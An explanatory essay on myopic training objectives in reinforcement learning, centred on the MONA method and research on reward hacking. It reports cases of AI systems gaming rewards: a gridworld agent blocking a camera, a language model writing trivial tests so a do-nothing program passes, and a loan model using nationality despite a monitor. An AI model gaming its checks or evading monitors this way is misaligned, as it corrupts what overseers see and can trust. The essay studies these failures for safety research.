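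MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. In take-or-invest at γ = 0.9, a trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would give +8 to an agent that has always taken and now invests. Once the agent always invests, the trainer would give 0 for investing and −0.8 for taking.

If feedback really is an advantage, the agent loses nothing by using a myopic objective. The advantages of all the actions in a state average to zero when weighted by how often the current policy chooses them. Feedback on later steps therefore also averages to zero, whatever the agent does now, and adding it to the credit for the present action adds noise without changing the average. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses the zero average of advantages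 in its proof that one method of learning from such feedback converges.

But the experiment only partly supports this view. A dog whose behaviour was acceptable before and is acceptable again has an advantage of about 0, yet its trainers punished it. They seem to have compared its behaviour partly with its past behaviour and partly with what they wanted.

TAMER also has trouble when feedback changes as the agent improves, because it treats feedback as a fixed quantity to predict. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a wheeled robot to drive forward when it saw a cylinder and, using many rewards in quick succession, to stay still when it saw a ball. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so the predicted reward for staying still fell below the predicted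 reward for driving.

The paper's own method, COACH, treats each reward as an advantage, so any positive reward makes the action more likely. It learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed on the two that combined simpler behaviours. One of the co-authors did the training, so this comparison is weak evidence about ordinary users. It does show that a short horizon isn't enough if the algorithm treats the feedback as measuring the wrong thing.

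### When data are scarce

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of where its actions lead, and with little data that model is poor. Suppose the agent in take-or-invest has ten different ways to invest. Each moves it to state B only 5% of the time, and otherwise leaves it in A with no reward. At γ = 0.9, repeating one of them until it works is worth 6.2 and always taking is worth 10, so the agent should keep taking.

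The agent doesn't know these probabilities. It tries each investment five times and then plans as if the observed frequencies were exact. At γ = 0.9, investing is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 11% of the time, so one success in five trials is enough to make an investment look worthwhile. The agent has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success in the 50 trials and therefore choosing a bad investment.

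An agent that plans with a smaller discount factor needs stronger evidence before it gives up a reward now. Its estimate of the chance that an investment works must exceed 1/γ − 1, which is 25% at γ = 0.8 and 43% at γ = 0.7. The last column of the table shows how much the agent loses through this caution when there is only one investment and it works 30% of the time. That investment is worth 14.6, so the agent should choose it.

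| γ used for planning | Successes needed in five trials | Chance of choosing a bad investment | Chance of choosing the good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 92% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 20% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1% | 16% |

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that planning with a smaller discount factor limits this kind of overfitting in general. A bound with two terms explains the trade-off. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the effective horizon that really applies is 100 steps. The agent plans with an effective horizon of H steps, using a model whose next-state probabilities are off by at most e in total variation. Its loss is then at most

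(100 − H) + 2eH(H − 1)

The first term is the most the agent can lose by giving later rewards too little weight. The second comes from errors in the model. It grows roughly with the square of H because a longer plan contains more steps at which the model can be wrong, and each error affects more of the reward that follows. The factor of 2 is there because the agent may both overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one.

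The sum is smallest at a horizon of 5 or 6 steps if e = 0.05, and at about 25 steps if e = 0.01. If e is 0.0025 or less, the full 100 steps are best. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much data roughly doubles the best horizon, up to the full length. But the bound is too loose to set γ. At e = 0.01, even with the best horizon, it guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 87 of a possible 100.

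The case for a short horizon therefore weakens as data accumulate. With 500 trials of each investment, an agent planning at γ = 0.9 would hardly ever choose a bad one, but an agent planning at γ = 0.7 would reject the good one however many trials it had, because 30% is below its threshold.

A designer who can roughly estimate the value of future states can use that estimate to make up for a short horizon. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) does this by reducing the discount factor from γ to λγ, where λ is between 0 and 1, and adding (1 − λ)γ times the estimated value of the next state to each reward. At λ = 1 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and at λ = 0 the agent is myopic and relies on the estimate for everything after the current reward, as in reward shaping.

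With intermediate values of λ, the designer's guess can be less accurate. In take-or-invest at γ = 0.9, a myopic agent invests only if the designer guesses that the difference in value between B and A is above 1.11. With λ = 0.5, any guess above 0.22 is enough. A larger λ also partly protects against an overly optimistic guess. If B actually gives a reward of only 0.5 per step and the designer still guesses a difference of 2, the agent wrongly invests at λ = 0.5 but not at λ = 0.8. The designer can start with a small λ and raise it as the agent gathers its own data.

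### When actions hardly affect later inputs

Even with plenty of data, a long horizon is pointless if the agent's choices have little effect beyond the current step, because the most a myopic agent can lose depends on how much it influences later states. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) treat each hint as a separate decision and get good results, even though a good hint ought to help with later questions too.

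Researchers worked with an online tutoring system for school science. When a student answers a question wrongly, the system can offer one form of help before asking the student to try again. Depending on the question, this may be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words, the first letter of the answer, or the removal of a wrong option. The system can also offer no help. To find out what works, the researchers had the system choose at random for several months, which gave them enough data to compare 43,355 pieces of help for 10,210 questions.

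For each question, the system learns which help has the highest average reward. The learning algorithm is a bandit, so it ignores how one piece of help might change the value of the next. The reward, however, isn't purely immediate:

reward = 0.4 × (second attempt correct) + 0.6 × (estimated ability over the session)

The ability estimate uses the student's first answers to all the questions in a practice session, including those answered after the help. So the horizon is one decision, but part of the reward measures what happens after that decision.

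A live test with over 166,000 practice sessions compared the learned choices with random ones. The share of correct second attempts rose in all six courses, by 4.0 to 9.8 percentage points. The share of sessions in which students reached the target of ten correct answers rose by 1.1 to 4.3 points, for example from 67.6% to 71.2% in biology. These gains show that a bandit can improve on random help, but the study didn't test whether a policy that plans a sequence of hints would do better.

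The random data suggest that such a policy would have little room to improve outcomes. Compared with no help, the average piece of help in biology raised the share of correct second attempts by 6.1 percentage points, but the share of successful sessions by only 0.6 points. The best help also seldom depended on the student. The researchers tested whether the system could do better by considering features such as a student's ability and response times. Among about 7,500 pieces of help, they found a significant improvement in second attempts for three and in ability for one. Most of the questions tested recall, and the researchers expect that individual differences might matter more for questions that require deeper understanding.

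### Shorter sums are less noisy

The tutoring data also show why long-term outcomes are hard to learn from. If rewards are independent, each with variance σ², the sum of h rewards has variance hσ². With a discount factor γ < 1, the variance stays finite over an infinite horizon, at σ²/(1 − γ²), which is 5.3σ² at γ = 0.9 and 50σ² at γ = 0.99. If rewards tend to be high or low together, the variance of the undiscounted sum grows faster, up to h²σ².

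Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and one action raises its own reward by 0.5 without affecting any others. With a horizon of one step, a standard test needs about 63 trials of each action to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the agent credits each action with the sum of 100 independent rewards, the test needs about 6,300. The other 99 rewards don't depend on the action, but they add noise to the total. Subtracting a value estimate removes only some of this noise.

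Schmucker and colleagues report both the noise and the apparent effects for 1,336 biology questions:

| Outcome | Variance | Average gap between best and worst help | Questions with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt correct | 0.221 | 0.230 | 83.2% |
| Ability over the session | 3.621 | 0.302 | 13.3% |
| Session completed | 0.084 | 0.042 | 9.6% |

With these variances and gaps, detecting a difference in ability takes nearly ten times as many students as detecting one in second attempts. Even this estimate is probably too optimistic, because much of the gap in ability could be luck. With about 420 trials per piece of help, the average in the data, six equally good pieces of help would show a gap of around 0.23 in ability by chance, which is most of the 0.302. For second attempts, chance would account for only about 0.06 of the 0.230. About 5% of the questions would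 also show a "significant" difference by chance.

The researchers therefore used the data to choose the objective for each question. The system finds the help with the highest combined reward and the help that most often leads to a correct second attempt. It uses the first only if its combined reward is significantly higher, and otherwise uses the second. For the average question, they found that training on second attempts was also the best way to raise ability, because the two outcomes are correlated and second attempts are much less noisy.

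A myopic objective works only if actions with higher immediate rewards also tend to be better in the long run. If an action's whole effect on reward comes ten steps later, a one-step horizon removes the noise from later rewards but also all information about that effect, and more data won't help.

### When the next reward points the wrong way

In some of the tutoring questions, the immediate outcome does point the wrong way. One question asks about proteins in cell membranes. After reading a paragraph from the lesson, 77% of students got the second attempt right, compared with 69% after a short hint that the prefix "mono-" means single. But students who saw the hint ended the session with a higher estimated ability, 0.195 against 0.088. The difference is within the margin of error for this one question, but the same pattern appears across the 178 biology questions where the choice of help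 had a detectable effect on ability:

| Help chosen to maximise | Second attempt correct | Ability over the session |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Second attempts | 67.2% | 0.250 |
| Ability | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| Combined reward | 63.7% | 0.332 |

Training on second attempts gives only a little over half of the available gain in ability. Help that nearly gives away the answer lets a student solve the current question but teaches little that is useful for the next one. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the ability figures have wide margins of error, about ±0.11. The combined reward fixes the problem without a longer horizon because it includes the later outcome directly.

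Recommendation systems face the same conflict on a larger scale. Suppose a news site can show its visitors either sensational or sober headlines. With sensational headlines, a visitor clicks on an average of one per visit and returns the next day with a probability of 0.90. With sober headlines, the visitor clicks on an average of only 0.8 per visit but returns with a probability of 0.95. A system that maximises the next click chooses the sensational headlines. Each visitor then makes 10 visits and 10 clicks on average, while sober headlines would bring 20 visits and 16 clicks.

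An ordinary test of clicks would also favour the sensational headlines, because their advantage appears on the first day while the harm builds up over weeks. The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* found a reversal of this kind, though it didn't compare a system trained on clicks with one trained on long-term use.

The news site can keep a one-step horizon if it also rewards a return visit. A visitor who comes back is worth about 16 future clicks under the better policy. Sober headlines then score 0.8 + 0.95 × 16 = 16.0 and sensational ones 1 + 0.90 × 16 = 15.4, so a myopic system chooses the sober ones. But the site has to estimate the value of a return visit, and if it sets that value below 4 clicks, the system goes back to sensational headlines.

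### Choosing a horizon

A designer can settle most cases by asking a few questions in this order:

1. **What does one reward already include?** If a person is judging where an action leads, adding up later rewards counts the future twice. The designer should also check whether an agent could earn praise for ever by not finishing.
2. **Do actions change later outcomes?** Choosing actions at random for a while and following the results, as the tutoring researchers did, answers this directly. If later outcomes don't change, a longer horizon adds only noise.
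3. **Can the reward include the later outcome?** A session score or the value of a return visit may be enough, and the learner can stay a bandit.
4. **Are there enough data to look further ahead?** If not, a smaller discount factor is safer for now, and the designer should raise it as the data grow.
5. **Does a longer horizon improve the real task?** Total reward can't answer this, because in mountain car the agents that collected the most praise never got up the hill.

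## Can a myopic objective prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The mountain-car agents did this when they collected praise by never finishing. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a one-step horizon to prevent reward hacking in far more capable systems, whose trainers might never notice it.

### One step or several

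Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds:

- **Single-step reward hacking:** one undesired action earns a high reward. For example, a chatbot may agree with a user's mistaken belief because users rate agreement highly.
- **Multi-step reward hacking:** an undesired strategy earns a high return, and at least two of its steps are necessary together but not sufficient alone. For example, an agent may weaken a test and later hand in faulty work that passes it.

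Multi-step hacks are usually harder to catch than single-step ones. Possible sequences of actions far outnumber single actions, and an early step can undermine the check on a later one. A long sequence can also lead to situations that the overseer (the person or system supplying the reward) has never seen and judges badly.

Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by patching, which means changing the reward so that it no longer favours the bad behaviour. This works only if somebody notices the behaviour, can design a fix and can replace the system before it does serious damage. Patching can also backfire, because if a developer penalises an agent whenever a monitor catches it, training over a long horizon may favour misbehaviour that the monitor misses. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a weak antibiotic that leaves behind the resistant bacteria.

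Scoring each step separately doesn't prevent reward hacking if training still adds up the scores, because an action then gets credit both for looking good and for setting up a high reward later.

### How MONA works

The proposed method is called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training credits each action with only two quantities, both of which arrive at once:

credit for an action = its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

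The approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. It can come from people's ratings, a model trained on such ratings or another AI system. It can also come from slower sources, such as a prediction market or a team of researchers, because the overseer can take as long as necessary during training. But the approval must not depend on what happened after the action. For example, a manager gives this kind of approval by approving a plan because it makes sense, rather than waiting to see the year's profits.

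Like reward shaping, approval can make a myopic agent act with foresight. The agent can even do better than the overseer would. Suppose an expert in take-or-invest always takes, but correctly believes that being in state B is worth 20. At γ = 0.9, the expert's own estimates give taking a score of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and investing a score of 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. An agent that imitated the expert would always take, but a MONA agent trained on these estimates would invest. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval equals the return an expert would expect from the next state onwards, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

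The method needs few changes to ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer lets the agent act as usual, splits each recorded run into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward, and then applies a standard policy gradient method.

### Which parts of the future the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling it. In the diagram, this means a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that quantity, to something that training credits to the action.

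In ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from the action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them.

Under MONA, the action still affects all those states, but the later ones no longer affect the agent's objective. The agent has a control incentive over only the state that the action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval. It gains nothing by weakening a test it will face ten steps later, unless the overseer approves of weakening it.

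This argument depends on the rule against using outcomes. If the overseer gave approval after seeing what followed, the diagram would have arrows from the later states to the approval, and the agent would again have an incentive to control those states.

The theorem leaves some problems open. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval within a single step, for instance by making a useless action sound promising to a human rater. It could also stumble into a longer hack. If the first step of a hack happens to earn a high score for some other reason, the agent may reach a position where completing the hack pays immediately. (Whether a trained agent has aims of its own that its training objective never rewarded is a further question.)

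Agents with longer horizons don't always get higher rewards. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent looking one step ahead gets the best possible return, 91, while an agent looking two steps ahead gets −91. As a rule of thumb, they expect longer horizons to produce more powerful agents and more multi-step hacking, but they can't prove it in general.

### Blocking the camera

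The simplest experiment uses a 4 × 4 grid with an agent, two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designer wants the agent to push exactly one box into the hole. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

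The agent can exploit this set-up by pushing a box in front of the camera. The episode then continues after the first box goes into the hole, so the agent can score with both. The designer's intended reward, which the agent never sees, gives 1 for the first box but −1 for each further one. If the honest solution takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20, the returns are:

| Strategy | Return the agent receives | Return the designer intended |
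|---|---|---|
| Push one box into the hole | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Block the camera, then push in both boxes | 1.80 | −0.20 |

The second box is worth as much as 100 steps of delay, so the hack increases the agent's total reward whenever the agent can finish it within the time limit. But blocking the camera earns no reward by itself, just as "invest" earns none in take-or-invest. A myopic agent therefore blocks the camera only if the overseer approves, and no sensible overseer would approve it here.

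Farquhar and colleagues simulated a good overseer by calculating the best policy for the intended reward and using its value function as the approval. With a horizon of one step, the agent learned to push in a single box and stop, but as the horizon grew, it increasingly learned to block the camera.

They then added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the one-step agent solved the task less reliably, and good performance required a longer horizon. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without any hacking. Removing the approval also made a longer horizon necessary, but led to less hacking than very noisy approval did. A plausible reason is that random errors sometimes give the wrong action a higher approval than the right one, which can't happen when approval is always zero.

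The longest safe horizon depends on how long the hack takes. In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it started hacking. A designer of a real system wouldn't know how long the shortest hack takes, so would have to guess cautiously.

To test whether MONA works only because the agent never discovers the hack, the researchers started with an agent that already hacked every time and trained it further with MONA. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed. Changing what training rewards was therefore enough to remove the hack, at least in this small world.

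The approval in these experiments came from the correct solution to the task. The experiments therefore show that a short horizon can stop a hack when the approval is accurate or has only random errors, but not that people could supply such approval for a task they don't fully understand.

### A model that writes its own tests

The second experiment uses a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a weaker form of approval. The model receives a programming problem in plain English and solves it in two steps. It first writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and then writes a program that should pass them.

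A separate copy of the model grades the tests. A test scores 1 if its input is valid and its output is correct, and 0.3 if only one of these holds. The grader's instructions don't include checking whether the tests cover the problem well. The program then earns a reward for the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The model can therefore cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivial.

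Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards on 649 problems, with ten runs each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests with the reward that the program earned later, whereas MONA credited them only with their own grade.

After about 500 updates, the ordinary agent was openly hacking its reward. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same constant. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

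The ordinary agent got more training reward, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have chosen it, even though the MONA agent did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

It is less obvious why the MONA agent wrote good tests. Ten copies of a trivial test are as correct as ten varied ones, so a grader that scored only correctness would rate them equally. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, raised this with David Lindner, one of MONA's inventors, in June 2025. Lindner replied that the model didn't write trivial tests to begin with, and MONA gave it no incentive to start. He added that the grader probably also gave thorough tests higher scores, although it wasn't instructed to. The team had not run the experiment with a grader that rewarded only correctness.

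MONA removed the pressure towards trivial tests, but it didn't keep the tests good by itself, so the result may not extend to other settings. A one-step horizon wouldn't have helped if the model had tended to write trivial tests from the start, or if the grader had scored them slightly higher. Lindner argued that the grader is a realistic stand-in for a human because it vaguely prefers sensible tests, just as a human would find ten identical tests odd without knowing exactly what was wrong.

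The experiment was also somewhat artificial. Gemini already had so much training in programming that the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn. They acknowledge that this may have affected what it tried during training.

In another two-step experiment, a language model assessed loan applications, with a monitor meant to prevent it from using applicants' nationality. The model learned to use nationality anyway under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

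A further experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce the hack that MONA was meant to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various forms of collusion but settled on normal competitive bidding, as they did under MONA.

### When approval depends on outcomes

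A one-step horizon may not prevent reward hacking if the overseer bases approval on a simulation of the rest of the task, which they might do when it is hard to forecast how useful an action will be. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task after each first step and used the result as the approval, and the hacking returned.

The simulation had added the later reward back into the credit for the first step. The agent no longer gained by preparing a hack for its own later use, but it did gain by preparing one for the fixed copy to complete. A one-step horizon therefore offers little protection if the reward for that step already includes the result of the hack.

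Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible sources of approval from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose value the overseer can't see |
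| A prediction market or expert team makes the forecast | Forecasters may expect a high reward without mentioning that a hack will produce it |
| The overseer finishes the task, and the result becomes the approval | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The AI system finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| The real outcome becomes the approval | The method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

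Their main experiments used the kind of approval in the second row, which they expect to be the right choice in many cases. It is less restrictive than the first because judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out. They leave finding the best compromise on this scale to later work.

### Learning the approval from examples

A real overseer would often be a trained model, whose errors are more complicated than random noise. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), by an independent researcher, began to test this in the camera gridworld. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

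| Training | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (original data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (original data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best pilot run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the first two rows come from the original team's released data, so they confirm the published contrast but don't independently replicate it. The last row comes from a small pilot by a single author. That run trained for 1,536 steps, enough for only about 30 full-length episodes, while the original runs had about a million steps. Most settings had only one run.

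The absence of hacking in the pilot is therefore weak evidence that a myopic objective prevents it, because an agent that fails at nearly everything would also fail to block the camera and score twice. Heath makes the same point, and adds that longer training might produce either a competent agent or a hacking one. The pilot doesn't show whether learned approval can be accurate enough to teach the task without also giving the hack high approval.

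### Is approval any safer than reward?

Researchers argued about the principle behind MONA years before anyone tested it. In 2020, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published a critique of myopic training, and Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied.

Ngo's first objection was that approval is much harder to give than reward. A program can learn Go from a rule that determines who won, but approval requires someone to judge every move in advance. Ngo estimated that this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

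He also argued that an overseer who can give good approval could give good rewards instead. Write M(s,a) for the approval of action a in state s. Then define a reward

R = M(s,a) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next state)

A far-sighted agent trained on R has the same best policy as a myopic agent trained on M. In take-or-invest at γ = 0.9, suppose the approvals equal the long-run values of 17.2 for "take", 18 for "invest", and 20 for staying in B. The formula then gives the original rewards: 17.2 − 0.9 × 18 = 1 for taking, 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0 for investing, and 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2 for staying in B.

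Ngo's third objection is that a competent overseer's approval would reward an agent for gaining power, just as ordinary rewards would. To train an agent that is good at achieving things, the overseer has to approve of actions that make success more likely. Money, influence and access to computers help with almost any goal, so the overseer would approve of acquiring them.

Shah agreed that approval is harder to give but argued that mistakes in it are less dangerous. A small mistake in a reward can give a disastrous strategy the highest score, and a far-sighted agent searches for whatever the mistake overvalues. Shah's example was a boat in a racing game that learned to circle for ever, collecting points instead of finishing. A person judging each action wouldn't have approved of going round in circles. An overseer who saw an agent seizing power to collect more berries would also disapprove,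 even if the plan worked.

Shah also doubted that anyone would want to convert approval into rewards, because the approval already shows which actions lead to good results, and after the conversion the agent would have to work this out again.

If the rewards are wrong by at most e at every step, a far-sighted agent can lose up to 2e/(1−γ) in return. A myopic agent can lose up to the same amount if its approvals are meant to equal the long-run values and are wrong by at most e. Since errors of the same size allow the same loss, Shah's claim depends on people making fewer serious mistakes when they judge an action than when they write down a reward for outcomes. Ngo doubted this for difficult tasks, where he expected overseers to judge an action mainly by imagining its outcome.

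Abram Demski, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that "myopic training" should mean training in which small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause large errors in the outcome, though he wasn't sure how to make this precise. He thought the length of the horizon was the wrong thing to look at. A developer can train a model with a one-step objective to imitate a far-sighted agent, and the result will be as dangerous as that agent. Hacking returned under simulated outcomes even though the horizon there was formally one step, which fits his point.

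Filan raised a version of Ngo's argument with Lindner, in which an overseer approves the first step of a hack because they can predict that the plan will succeed but not how. For example, an agent might propose a business plan, and the overseer might correctly foresee large profits but not the fraud that will produce them. An overseer who foresaw neither would have no reason to approve the plan, and one who foresaw both would refuse.

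Lindner accepted that a manipulative strategy could be the best one under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because training proceeds by small changes and each change towards the hack would have to look better to the overseer than the alternatives. He also expected Filan's intermediate case to be rare when a person thinks through a plan, though he agreed that it could occur with a prediction market.

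The experiments settle only part of this dispute. In the test-writing task, the same step-by-step scores produced a hack only when training added them up. This supports Shah's side in practice, because it shows that the horizon can make a large difference with the kind of imperfect feedback a developer might really have.

But the experiments don't refute Ngo's equivalence. In the camera gridworld, one could use his formula to convert the approval into rewards, and the honest solution would also be the best policy for a far-sighted agent trained on them. Testing his claim would require comparing MONA with ordinary training on the best rewards that the same overseer could design. The experiments also provide little evidence about power-seeking, because a 4 × 4 grid and a two-step programming exercise offer no power worth seeking.

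### What the method gives up

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only a single step. In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. This hack needs no preparation in the first step, so MONA did not discourage it, though the penalty on long programs did. MONA also cannot prevent a chatbot from flattering its users in individual replies.

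The designer therefore has to choose steps short enough to judge. In the interview with Filan, Lindner advised using the longest step in which the system can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. That step might be short for a very capable system, and nobody knows how short.

MONA's other drawback is that it loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would have made this move hard or impossible to learn. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. In most other tasks, a baffling strategy that scores well could be either a discovery or a hack, and MONA gives up many discoveries to avoid the hacks.

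Filan thought the example overstated the drawback, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. He suggested training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement, to measure how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea and was fairly optimistic about the result. He often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself, so an agent trained on his approval might become a better researcher than he is.

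Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They judged that such systems could do only limited harm, and that developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust monitoring to catch them all.

Lindner was slightly more favourable in June 2025, when he told Filan that MONA could plausibly improve performance in the near term because the rewards developers actually use are often flawed. He also described ordinary training from human feedback as "kind of MONA already", since it usually scores one response at a time. For agents that work for a day, he suggested judging their approach after an hour. But he said the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations and had not achieved them, partly because the language models available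 when the project began were too weak to learn such tasks by reinforcement learning.

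## Does an agent trained on the next reward ignore the future?

A one-step horizon, as in MONA, limits what training credits to an action. People who want a short-sighted agent usually hope for more, namely that the trained agent won't give up reward now to get more later. That hope combines three claims:

1. The objective credits each action only with its own reward.
2. The learning procedure as a whole, including any selection among trained versions, favours only behaviour that earns more at the next step.
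3. The trained system doesn't act for the sake of later reward.

A training procedure can favour long-term results even when its objective is myopic. If a company trains ten recommenders with γ = 0 and after a month keeps the one whose users clicked most, this selection favours a recommender that happened to build a loyal audience.

A fully myopic training procedure can also produce a system that acts with foresight. Suppose a supervised learner imitates a take-or-invest expert who always invests. Training scores each answer by whether it matches the expert's, and no answer affects the next example, but the trained agent still invests.

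Training on the next reward can produce a far-sighted program even without an expert. If the action with the highest immediate reward also leads to the best next state in every training situation, a program that maximises the next reward and one that maximises the long-run return get identical scores. They behave differently only in new situations where the two aims conflict. If such conflicts occur during training, the far-sighted program gets less immediate reward, and the updates move the agent away from it.

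### An agent that plays against its past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether supposedly myopic learners ignore later rewards. Their environment is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent's opponent is its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
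| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now and lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is better in the long run if γ is above 0.5, the same threshold as in take-or-invest. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, so a learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

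The agent can't observe its previous action, and its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. When trained with REINFORCE and γ = 0, it almost never learned to cooperate.

They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. After every T steps, it ranks the learners by their reward on the last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes the learning rates. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and small values of T, the learners often failed the test, although each one still used γ = 0 for its own updates.

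A short calculation shows why. Let d be the probability of defecting. REINFORCE with γ = 0 takes the previous action as given, so raising d from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the expected reward. The outer loop compares learners whose previous action usually came from the same policy as their present one. The expected reward of such a learner is

(1 − d) − (1 − d)/2 − 1/2 = −d/2

This falls as d rises, so selection favours cooperation even though the individual updates favour defection. With shorter intervals, selection acts more often. Larger populations are more likely to contain a few learners that cooperate a lot, which selection then copies.

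Cooperation appeared even at T = 1, so it does not require an outer loop that looks several steps ahead. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also relies on a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too. A learner that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and −0.5 from then on, so its advantage over steady cooperators lasts only one step.

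To separate the two explanations, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the sum of the last T rewards. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer horizon were the cause. To examine the correlation, they used a learner with no outer loop.

### A wrong estimate that looks like foresight

That learner used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. With γ = 0, each estimate is the average immediate reward that followed the action. The learner acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise picked the action with the higher estimate.

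If both previous actions were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent that tends to repeat its choices mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Since it can't see its previous action, it may attribute the difference to its present action.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and its estimates for cooperating and defecting were both close to −0.07. In the other 20, it settled on defecting, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The cooperation persisted in runs extended from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

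This result depended on an artificial memory of one bad experience with defecting and a starting state in which the agent had supposedly just cooperated. Without that preparation, the agent always learned to defect. The agent also cooperated because of a mistaken estimate, not to secure later reward. If it could see its previous action, it would find that defecting earns 0.5 more whichever action came before. So setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but we can learn little from these runs about how often it fails in ordinary use.

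### Forecasts and news feeds

The same paper includes a supervised version of the test. At each step, a predictor forecasts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best forecast for that step is 0 for each. But if the second forecast is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. A second forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step, but removes 1 from the expected squared error at the next step if the first number normally has a variance of 1.

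Ordinary supervised training kept the forecast close to zero, while population-based training with large populations often raised it above 0.5. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* offers an explanation for the ordinary case. Each update strengthens the parts of a network that would have reduced the present loss, so parts that increase the present loss to reduce it on later examples become relatively weaker. The network therefore doesn't coordinate its outputs across examples, even when doing so would lower its total loss.

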